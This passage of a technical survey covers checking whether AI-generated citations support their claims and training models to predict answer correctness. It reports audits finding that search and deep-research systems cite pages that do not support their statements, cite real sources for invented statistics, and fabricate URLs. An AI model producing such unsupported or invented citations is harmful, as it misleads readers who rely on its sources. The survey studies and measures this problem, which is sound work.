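For C2, the passage names Reyes as the designer of the approach roads only. Suppose the raw scores are 0 for entailment, 0.41 for neutral and 0.92 for contradiction. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 5, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of entailment then serves as the support score. For the whole bridge answer, the checker might give these scores:

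- C1: 0.97.
- C2: 0.20.
- C3: 0.55. The survey confirms the figure of 40,000, but only for 1998.
- C4: no score, because the checker has no passage to read. A zero would wrongly suggest that it had read one and found no support.

The embedding models that find passages mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so they can't score whether a source supports a claim. A page stating that Reyes did not design the bridge is about as close in topic to C2 as a page stating that he did.

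In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They then prompted a language model to judge separately whether each cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 81% and 96% of citations were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. GPT-5.4's citations were on topic 94% of the time and supported the claim 48% of the time.

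More searching widened the gap between the share of citations that were on topic and the share that supported their claims. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls (such as searches), 79% of its citations supported their claims. With a limit of 150 calls, 17% did, although 99% were still on topic. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share that supported their claims fell from 80% to 58%. A system that checks only for matching topics would have missed nearly all of this decline.

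### Choosing a checker

A developer can use a small NLI classifier unmodified, fine-tune a checker for the task, as in MiniCheck and Verif.ai, or prompt a large general model. The published accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which option is most accurate, but the differences in cost are clearer.

Small classifiers need little computing time. In the fact-checking system that *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes, an NLI model takes about 0.025 seconds to check one proposed verdict against its passages. The 8-billion-parameter language model that writes the verdict takes 1.26 seconds, about 50 times as long.

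How accurate these classifiers are on their own is harder to establish. In *Trust but Verify*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested four ready-made NLI models on 2,287 claims from FEVER and reported accuracies between 36% and 42%. Always answering "contradiction" would have scored about 36%. One model's name indicates that it was trained partly on FEVER, so a score this close to chance suggests a fault in the set-up, such as mismatched labels, more than a limit of NLI.

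Fine-tuning can make a model better at checking a particular kind of text. Onweller and colleagues report that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached an average F1 of 80% on AttributionBench, a 2024 test of whether sources support statements. But a fine-tuned model may do worse on unfamiliar material. The language model in R2VC, trained on the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, was right on 87.8% of VitaminC's test claims and 74.5% of FEVER's, though FEVER may also be the harder test.

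A prompted model needs no training, but it costs more per check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to check sentences in up to five steps, each with at least one call to the model. The model chose from six labels and matched the final human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. After allowing for chance, two people labelling the same sentences agreed with each other slightly more often than the model agreed with the final labels.

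Standard NLI examples are short, and a checker's accuracy can fall on long, untidy documents. One solution is to score each paragraph separately and keep the highest score, but this gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly finds support in 2% of irrelevant paragraphs, and its mistakes are independent, it will find support in at least one of 16 such paragraphs about 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

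Passages can also be too short. When Rawte and colleagues replaced the full evidence with a short extract, accuracy on FEVER fell by 4 to 18 points, depending on the model. A large model can read a whole page at once if the developer supplies it, but Onweller and colleagues' topic check received at most 5,000 characters of each page, so it could have missed relevant text further down.

A reasonable compromise is to run the small classifier on every claim and send only the doubtful ones to a large model. C3, which scored 0.55, would be sent on, while C1, at 0.97, would not. Even a perfect reader might be unsure about C3, because whether a 1998 survey supports "carries 40,000 vehicles a day" depends on how strictly one reads the present tense. Such ambiguity also affects comparisons between checkers. Seo and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Onweller and colleagues, tested fact verifiers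 on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous labels substantially changed the rankings.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Judgements about single claims can be combined into two measures of a whole answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

citation recall = (statements their citations fully support) / (all statements that need a citation)

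citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

Recall falls when an answer leaves statements without adequate sources, and precision falls when it cites pages that don't help support them. A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. For example, the statement "The bridge opened in 1932 to a design by Reyes" might cite one page that gives only the opening year and another that gives only the designer. Both citations count because the two pages together support the whole statement.

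The results depend on how finely one divides the answer. Suppose a strict reader accepts only the citation for C1. Counting by claims gives the bridge answer a recall of 1/4 and a precision of 1/3. Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, which makes both measures zero because neither sentence has full support and the good citation for 1932 does not count.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues applied the measures to four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators judged the answers to a varied set of 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggested that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but often included material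 that didn't answer the question.

### Later audits

Citations remained unreliable in later systems. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to examine 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers lacked full support.

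An answer fails this test if even one statement lacks support, so pass rates are lower for answers than for statements. If each statement had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, 17% of answers with five statements would pass (0.7⁵). About half of GPT-4o's answers passed, so either its answers contained few statements or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers.

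In medicine, a source that fully supports a claim may still not be enough. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, also considers whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation, which depends on factors such as the study's design and population.

Newer "deep research" systems run many searches and write long reports, often using several models in sequence. Hirsch and colleagues audited three open-source systems on 20 questions and found citation recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, repeatedly cited real sources for invented statistics.

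They also traced each error to the component that introduced it. In AI-Q, short extracts from single documents were wrong 3.8% of the time, but notes that combined several documents were wrong 70.8% of the time. On a larger set of 50 questions, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%. Giving its final writer the extracts instead of the notes raised recall to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. The standard error on each recall figure is about four points, so the gain in recall is uncertain. Still, the result is consistent with the error rates and suggests that a support checker should read the original passage, not another model's summary of it.

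Other audits give very different rates. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search and research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the DeepResearch Bench benchmark measured citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

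Some of this variation comes from the methods. Onweller and colleagues' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may include sentences the citation was never meant to cover. Audits also differ in how they treat links that lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. If 10 of 100 citations have invented addresses and 72 of the other 90 support their claims, accuracy is 80% when the invented addresses are excluded and 72% when they are counted as failures.

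### R2VC

An audit measures how often citations fail, but a working system also has to reach a verdict on each claim. R2VC, whose name stands for "retrieve, reason, verify, calibrate", combines an NLI model with a trained confidence score. Its input is a single claim, and its output is a verdict of True, False or Uncertain, with citations and a probability that the verdict is right. It has these stages:

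1. A keyword search and an embedding search each return up to 200 paragraphs from Wikipedia. The system rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average and keeps the best 24 paragraphs.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate verdicts. For each one it receives a random selection of 16 paragraphs and different settings for how freely it chooses words.
3. An NLI model compares the claim with every paragraph behind each candidate, and a formula combines the results into a verifier score.
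4. A calibrator estimates the probability that each candidate is right.
5. The system returns the candidate with the highest probability if that probability is at least 0.60 and the verifier score is at least 0.55. Otherwise it returns Uncertain.

Dixit and Pandey trained the language model on VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Often one sentence supports a claim and another refutes it, even though the two differ only slightly. They first trained the model to reproduce correct verdicts, then to prefer them to verdicts with the wrong label or mismatched citations.

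The verifier score has six ingredients:

- *E*, entailment: the highest entailment probability for any paragraph.
- *V*, coverage: the average of the six highest entailment probabilities.
- *K*, contradiction: the highest contradiction probability.
- *L*, consistency: whether the candidate's label matches the label the NLI results imply (0, 0.5 or 1).
- *A*, alignment: how far the candidate cites the paragraphs with the highest entailment.
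- *Q*, citation validity: how closely the words and numbers in the best-matching paragraph resemble those in the claim.

score = 0.6*E* + 0.2*V* − 0.3 × max(0, *K* − *E*) + 0.1*L* + 0.1*A* − 0.1(1 − *Q*)

Suppose entailment is 0.9, coverage 0.5, contradiction 0.1, consistency 1, alignment 1 and citation validity 0.8. Contradiction is lower than entailment, so the contradiction penalty is zero.

score = 0.54 + 0.10 − 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.82

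This is well above the threshold of 0.55. The formula seems less suited to false claims. If entailment is 0.1, coverage 0.05 and contradiction 0.9, and the other values stay the same, the score is 0.01. The system would then return Uncertain even though its evidence refutes the claim and the candidate verdict of False is correct. Dixit and Pandey's pseudocode also passes the candidate's verdict to the verifier, so the program may handle such cases differently from the printed formula.

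The verifier score is not a probability, so a further step converts it into one. The calibrator uses logistic regression, which multiplies each of several inputs by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇*x*₇))

The seven inputs are the verifier score, the consistency and alignment values, the language model's average log-probability for its words, the share of candidates with the same label, the number of paragraphs used, and the length of the explanation. Dixit and Pandey chose the weights using 10,000 further VitaminC examples where they knew whether the selected verdict was right.

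On FEVER, accuracy rose from 74.54% for a single verdict with retrieval to 84.71% for the full system. The Brier score improved from 0.095 to 0.083, and ECE from 0.0143 to 0.0125. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

| Version tested on FEVER | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R2VC | 84.71% | 0.083 | 0.0125 |
| Without the preference training | 83.02% | 0.091 | 0.0138 |
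| One candidate instead of 16 | 78.78% | 0.088 | 0.0133 |
| Without the calibrator | 77.48% | 0.161 | 0.0312 |
| Without selection by the verifier | 76.24% | 0.093 | 0.0140 |

Removing the calibrator lowers accuracy because the system uses the calibrator's probabilities to choose a verdict. It also uses them to decide when to return Uncertain, which counts as correct for FEVER claims labelled "not enough info". Some of the accuracy gained by using the calibrator may therefore come from abstaining on the right claims.

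Another comparison keeps the retriever and language model the same and changes only how the system chooses among the 16 candidates. Choosing by the language model's own probabilities gave 75.87%, a majority vote gave 78.11%, and the NLI verifier gave 80.30%. The full system, with calibration and abstention, again reached 84.71%. The separate verifier did better than the language model's own probabilities, as in GopherCite, but only about two points better than a majority vote.

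Some of the published numbers warrant caution. As Dixit and Pandey add the first four components one at a time, accuracy rises by 1.69 or 1.70 points at every step on FEVER and by 1.99 or 2.00 on VitaminC, though measured results are seldom so regular. All eight figures for the "NLI-only baseline" are identical to the starting model's, so they give no independent evidence of what the NLI model can do alone. Some appendix tables are labeled "placeholder values".

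The VitaminC result is also easy to overrate, because both the language model and the calibrator were trained on that dataset. R2VC scored 99.78% there in one table and 97.51% in another. On HoVer, whose claims often require evidence from several articles, its accuracy was 61.42%, or 73.25% when the researchers supplied the right documents.

Dixit and Pandey also classified 250 of the system's errors by hand. The largest group was retrieval failures, in which the search had usually found a page about something else with a similar name. These errors had the highest confidence. If R2VC found a page about another bridge of the same name, the passage could match C1 perfectly but be useless as evidence. When the evidence was merely thin, confidence was lower and the system often abstained.

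The sample deliberately covered different levels of confidence, so it doesn't show how common each error is overall. When the researchers supplied the correct documents for FEVER, accuracy rose only to 86.80%, so better retrieval would fix only a small share of the errors on that dataset.

R2VC receives and judges one claim at a time, so a separate program would have to split the bridge answer into C1 to C4 first. Each claim takes about 21 seconds on a high-end Nvidia chip, and checking all four in turn would take 83 seconds. R2VC would spend nearly all of that time writing candidate verdicts.

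### CaLM

R2VC runs a classifier on each passage. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CaLM*, instead used a smaller language model to test whether the cited documents are enough to answer the original question. A large model reads the retrieved documents and writes an answer with citations. The smaller model then receives the question and only the cited documents, and writes its own answer. If the two answers are similar enough, the system accepts the large model's answer.

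In one of their examples, the question is to name a film with Glenn Ford in the cast. The large model names two films but cites a document for only one, *The Brotherhood of the Bell*. The smaller model can produce only that title from the cited document. The system keeps the matching title and its document, adds new documents and prompts the large model to revise its answer. The other film was also correct, but the large model had not cited the document that supported it.

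The method relies on smaller models depending more on what they read because they know less. To test this, Hsu and colleagues gave models of different sizes sets of five documents containing about 27%, 56% or 78% of the required answers. Within a family of models, the smaller ones usually gained relatively more from better documents. Across three question-answering datasets, CaLM improved on earlier methods by an average of 1.5 to 7 points, without fine-tuning.

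CaLM compares answers fairly crudely. It uses ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share, and Hsu and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked well. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1931" share three of their four word pairs, a score of 0.75, so CaLM would accept the answer even though the years differ. An NLI model would be more likely to detect the difference. CaLM also stops after a fixed number of attempts and returns its last answer even if the two models' answers still don't match.

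### DAVinCI's confidence cut-off

DAVinCI, the system in *Trust but Verify*, uses an NLI model to label a claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and takes the probability of the chosen label as its confidence. If the confidence is below 0.6, DAVinCI changes the label to "not enough info".

This step, which Rawte and colleagues call recalibration, is actually a rule for abstaining. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a group of claims and is right about only 60% of them. A calibrator would lower those scores to about 0.6. The cut-off leaves the scores and labels unchanged, so the model remains just as overconfident. Rawte and colleagues report neither a Brier score nor ECE, which could have shown whether the scores matched the results.

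The cut-off can raise accuracy simply because "not enough info" is the correct label for many claims. In CLIMATE-FEVER, the second dataset used to test DAVinCI, 996 of 1,535 claims have that label. A program that always gave it would be right 65% of the time, while DAVinCI's best accuracy was 66%. In the version of FEVER used, only 30% of claims have the label, and raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered one model's accuracy from 42% to 31%, close to what it would have scored by always giving that label.

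With a cut-off of 0.6, C1 would keep its "supported" label. C2's most likely label is contradiction, but its probability is 0.5, so the rule would change the label to "not enough info". C3, at 0.55, would get the same label, and so presumably would C4, which has no passage. A reader would see the same label for a claim that the evidence probably contradicts, one that rests on an old survey and one for which the search found nothing.

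## Training a second model to predict correctness without sources

A confidence model can score C4, the claim that the bridge closed for repairs in 2019, even though the search found no passage for it. Suppose it gives C4 a 0.6. Developers can get such a score by prompting a model, comparing several of its answers, reading its internal activity, or training a separate model on graded answers.

### Ways to get a confidence value

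In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether a proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability it gave to "(A)" P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, gave badly calibrated scores that mostly stayed near 50%. Twenty examples made the scores much better calibrated but did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

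Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. If a model has answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other names once each, the list gives a clue about whether an answer is correct. This worked better for short answers than long ones. Models of every size graded answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

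A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is useful when a company doesn't publish its model's internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained on human feedback, which tends to spoil the calibration of those probabilities. On 1,000 trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.164 for P(True). Asking for two guesses, each with its own probability, lowered ECE to 0.050. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help. On TruthfulQA, the collection of common falsehoods on which GopherCite also did poorly, ECE was 0.389, so the stated percentages were close to useless there.

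Agreement among samples requires no question about confidence at all. The system asks the generator the same thing several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers match. In Tian and colleagues' test with ten samples, this gave ChatGPT an ECE of 0.140 on the trivia questions. The difficulty is that "Reyes" and "The designer was Reyes" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers that have the same meaning and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups:

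entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the probability in the first group, and so on. Suppose the generator names the bridge's designer ten times, with seven answers meaning Reyes and three meaning someone else. Estimating the shares by counting gives an entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten answers mean Reyes, the entropy is zero. Low entropy shows that the generator is consistent, but a generator that learned the wrong name will repeat it consistently.

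A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It is often a logistic regression, the method R2VC uses to calibrate its verdicts, with thousands of activations as inputs. Researchers train it on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly. Probes take almost no compute to run, but they need access to the model's activations, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

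It is also unclear what probes detect. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several conflicting results from 2025. Orgad and colleagues found that a model can encode the right answer internally even when it writes a wrong one. Yeongbin Seo and colleagues attributed much of probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one. If Chi and colleagues are right, a probe would miss the confident mistakes that a reader most needs to know about.

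The remaining method is to train a whole language model to predict correctness. In an early version, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On trivia questions like those in its training data, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, it reached only 0.606, but this rose to 0.853 once the training data included that task. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant evidence. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it was 18% without the relevant Wikipedia article and 78% with it.

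### Generalized Correctness Models

Much of this work had models assess their own answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, asked whether that was necessary, and found that a separate model did better when it learned from the records of many generators. They built it as follows:

1. A generator answers questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. It writes a full response, about 200 tokens (word fragments) long on average, and not just a letter.
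2. A judge model that has the answer key marks the response right or wrong.
3. The researchers combine the exam question, the generator's name and its response into one prompt, which ends by asking whether the response is correct. The label is "yes" or "no".
4. They fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, to predict the label.
5. For a new response, the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to "yes" is the confidence value.

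The labels are only ever "yes" or "no", but training on them can still produce graded probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p* when the answer is right and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. Suppose that, of all the answers the model can't tell apart, 70% are right. Its average penalty on them is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7, so the model does best by stating the true frequency. In practice, calibration also depends on training details. For example, when Xiao and colleagues updated the model after every example instead of every 16, ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.146.

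One kind of second model learned from about 10,000 graded responses by a single generator. The other kind, the Generalized Correctness Model, learned from the combined records of eight generators from Alibaba, Meta and Google, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results below are for two of those eight generators, on questions not used in training.

| Source of the confidence value | Llama3.1-8B: ECE | AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE | AUROC |
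|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Stated percentage, no training | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Stated percentage from Qwen3-32B, shown five similar graded responses | 0.103 | 0.862 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on this generator's record | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight generators' records | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

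Stated percentages are still better calibrated than P(True), as Tian and colleagues had found, but the difference looks small compared with the effect of training. Kapoor and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that prompting alone is not enough and that a model needs graded examples. Showing a larger model a few graded responses in the prompt gives part of the benefit without training, but it took about 2.6 seconds per response, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained model.

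The model trained on eight records had a higher AUROC than the single-generator model for all eight generators, by an average of 0.041. Calibration was about the same. The eight-record model also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only to predict its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

Some of this advantage may come from having more data, since the general model saw about eight times as many graded responses as each single-generator model. Xiao and colleagues trained a single-generator model for Llama3.1-8B until it stopped improving, and it still scored only 0.894, against 0.912 for a general model trained the same way. This rules out too little training time as the cause, but not too few examples. The cause may not matter much to a developer who wants a working system, because graded responses from other generators are often easier to collect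 than new questions with reliable answers.

The general model also worked on generators it had not been trained on. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a model trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the general model and the one trained on Qwen3-32B's own record performed equally well.

### What the score depends on

Xiao and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see which of them mattered. They trained and tested new versions on Llama3.1-8B's responses.

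| What the second model sees | AUROC, trained on one generator | AUROC, trained on eight |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| The question and the letter chosen | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| The question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

If the second model sees only the question, it can only learn which kinds of question a generator tends to get wrong. This helps considerably, and it works better with records from eight generators than from one, because many of the same questions are hard for different generators. If the second model also sees the chosen answer, it can compare that answer with what it learned about the subject in its own training. The full response adds the generator's reasoning and wording, such as whether it wrote "4" or "I believe the answer is 4".

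Splitting an answer into claims can easily remove wording that would help the confidence model. If the generator wrote "I think Reyes designed it" and the splitter returned "Reyes designed the bridge", the useful clue "I think" would be lost. The confidence model, like the support checker, should therefore receive the original sentence along with the claim.

Removing the generator's name has a smaller effect. The version that saw only the chosen letter dropped from 78.9% to 76.3% accuracy at predicting whether the answer was right, and its AUROC barely changed.

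The general model transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new generators. After training on MMLU, it ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers on the trivia dataset TriviaQA about as well as a model trained on TriviaQA did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its probabilities matched the actual rate of correct answers less closely, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. An adjustment after training, fitted to 5% of TriviaQA, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

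Each question in MMLU and TriviaQA has one accepted answer, whereas C1 to C4 are separate claims from a paragraph about a bridge that few people have written about. A confidence model trained on exam questions might well rank the four claims sensibly, but I would not read its 0.6 for C4 as a 60% chance that C4 is correct without first testing the model on similar claims.

### Whether a generator has inside information about its errors

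One argument for having a generator assess itself is that it computed the answer, so it may retain internal signs of uncertainty that no other model can access. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's.

| Generator | Second model | Answer hidden: accuracy | AUROC | Answer shown: accuracy | AUROC |
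|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

The paper most prominently compares 77.6% with 78.2%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would do about as well as either model. AUROC is more informative because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. By AUROC, the two models are almost equally good at predicting Llama3-70B's correctness, and Qwen2.5-72B is somewhat better than the other model at predicting its own.

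When the second model can see the answer, Qwen2.5-72B judges both generators' answers better than Llama3-70B does. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly. Any extra information Llama3-70B has about its own answers helps less than that knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues tried a similar test in 2022 with two models that had the same design but different training text. Each model gave slightly higher P(IK) scores, its estimates of the probability that it knows the answer, to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could. They then trained each model to predict its own correctness and the other's. Model B predicted its own correctness better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846, but both models predicted A's correctness equally well.

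Ashuach and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Over full test sets, a probe on the answering model was not reliably better than probes on the other two. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's errors fairly well just by detecting signs that Gemma itself would fail.

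So they looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own probe now did better. In a version of the test with a fourth model, of 32 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 higher on two of the three factual datasets. The lead appeared only in the middle and later layers of the network, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model recalled a fact. The probe had no lead in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty lies mostly in the problem itself, where any model can detect it.

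The advantage seems real but is of little practical use. The published differences imply that even a model's own probe had an AUROC below 0.6 on these disputed questions, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict simple features of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and another model on the same examples. Llama 70B then predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap.

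In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

I don't think this contradicts Xiao and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. A generator might predict perfectly that its answer to "Who designed the bridge?" would begin with R, for "Reyes", whether or not Reyes designed the bridge. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, noting that correctness depends on the truth about the question, which the model can't access directly.

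The two abilities could still be connected. If a generator can anticipate that its answers would be split between Reyes and someone else, it has a reason to give a low confidence. But the advantage Binder and colleagues found was limited. Models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user challenged it. On that task, Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

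Researchers also disagree about whether the simpler results show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model can predict itself better than it predicts another because the two had different training data or built-in tendencies. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds that, in the tests it examines, a simple probe on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them) does as well as the model's own reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answers. This result also concerns behaviour rather than correctness, so it gives little reason to use a generator as its own confidence model.

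### Confidence during writing

Other researchers assume that a confidence model has to be specific to its generator. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, argue that a developer can't simply copy confidence scores from a more advanced model, because one model's uncertainty may not match another's. Their method, FineCE, scores an answer while it is still incomplete. To create a training label, they give the generator a question and the beginning of an answer, have it finish the answer many times, and record the share of attempts that end correctly.

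On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, FineCE's average AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.78 for three open models, higher than the scores of two earlier methods that also score answers step by step. These comparisons show that the method works, but they don't test the assumption behind it. To test it, Han and colleagues would have had to train a confidence model on one generator's attempts and use it on another's.

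For unfinished answers, the assumption is partly true by definition. Suppose two generators have written the same first half of a solution. The stronger one may finish it correctly 90% of the time and the weaker one 40% of the time, so no single score can be right for both. But the truth of a finished claim, such as that Reyes designed the bridge, doesn't depend on which generator made it, although the generator's record may affect how much one should trust the claim.

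Labels about unfinished answers have to come from the generator itself, but Han and colleagues' argument doesn't require the second model to be a copy of that generator. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that another model can learn the generator's record just as well.

### Choosing the second model

The second model could be the generator itself, a smaller model or a model from another family. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the second model's knowledge of the subject matters more than its relation to the generator. They had each of five small models assess the answers of all five, without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B, which tended to be the strongest, was the most accurate at assessing every generator's answers, including its own. Gemma3-4B's AUROC on its own answers was 0.587, while Qwen3-8B's on those answers was 0.822.

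Xiao and colleagues trained three Gemma3 models, each on the graded responses of a single generator, and measured how often they correctly predicted whether a response was right. Model size had the expected effect on accuracy.

| Generator | Gemma3-4B as second model | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

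A larger model can judge a smaller one's answers well, but a smaller model is much less useful for judging a larger one. Gemma3-4B predicts whether Gemma3-27B is correct with 79.4% accuracy, which is hardly better than the 78.8% it would get by always predicting "yes", since Gemma3-27B answers 78.8% of the questions correctly.

A broad record can make up for some of the difference in size. The general model based on Qwen3-8B predicted whether Qwen2.5-72B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.840, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B trained to judge itself (0.838). On Llama3-70B's answers, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself and 0.875 for Qwen2.5-72B. So a weaker model can predict a stronger one's errors, at least on exam questions. It may do so largely by learning where generators tend to fail, since it often won't know the right answer itself. This should work best for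 familiar kinds of mistake and worst for an isolated false fact, such as the wrong designer for a bridge.

The agreement rate that Ashuach and colleagues measured among three models from three companies gives some reason to doubt the usual argument for choosing another family, which is that its errors will be different. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²), and the second model would be wrong on 30% of the questions the generator got wrong. If they are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, they are both wrong on 20%, so the second model is wrong on about two-thirds of the questions the generator gets wrong (0.2/0.3).

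That calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because two models can both be wrong about the bridge's designer but name different people. The second model may then still give "Reyes" a low score. The harm comes when both models have learned the same false name, which can happen even if the second model is larger or comes from another company.

Given these results, I would choose the most knowledgeable model that is practical to run on every claim, and train it on graded answers from several generators, including the one it will check. Between two equally good candidates, I would prefer the one from a different model family than the generator, though there is little evidence that this helps. Most of these tests used models with 72 billion parameters or fewer. A developer whose generator is among the strongest available may also have no access to a more knowledgeable model.

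## Getting labels to train the second model

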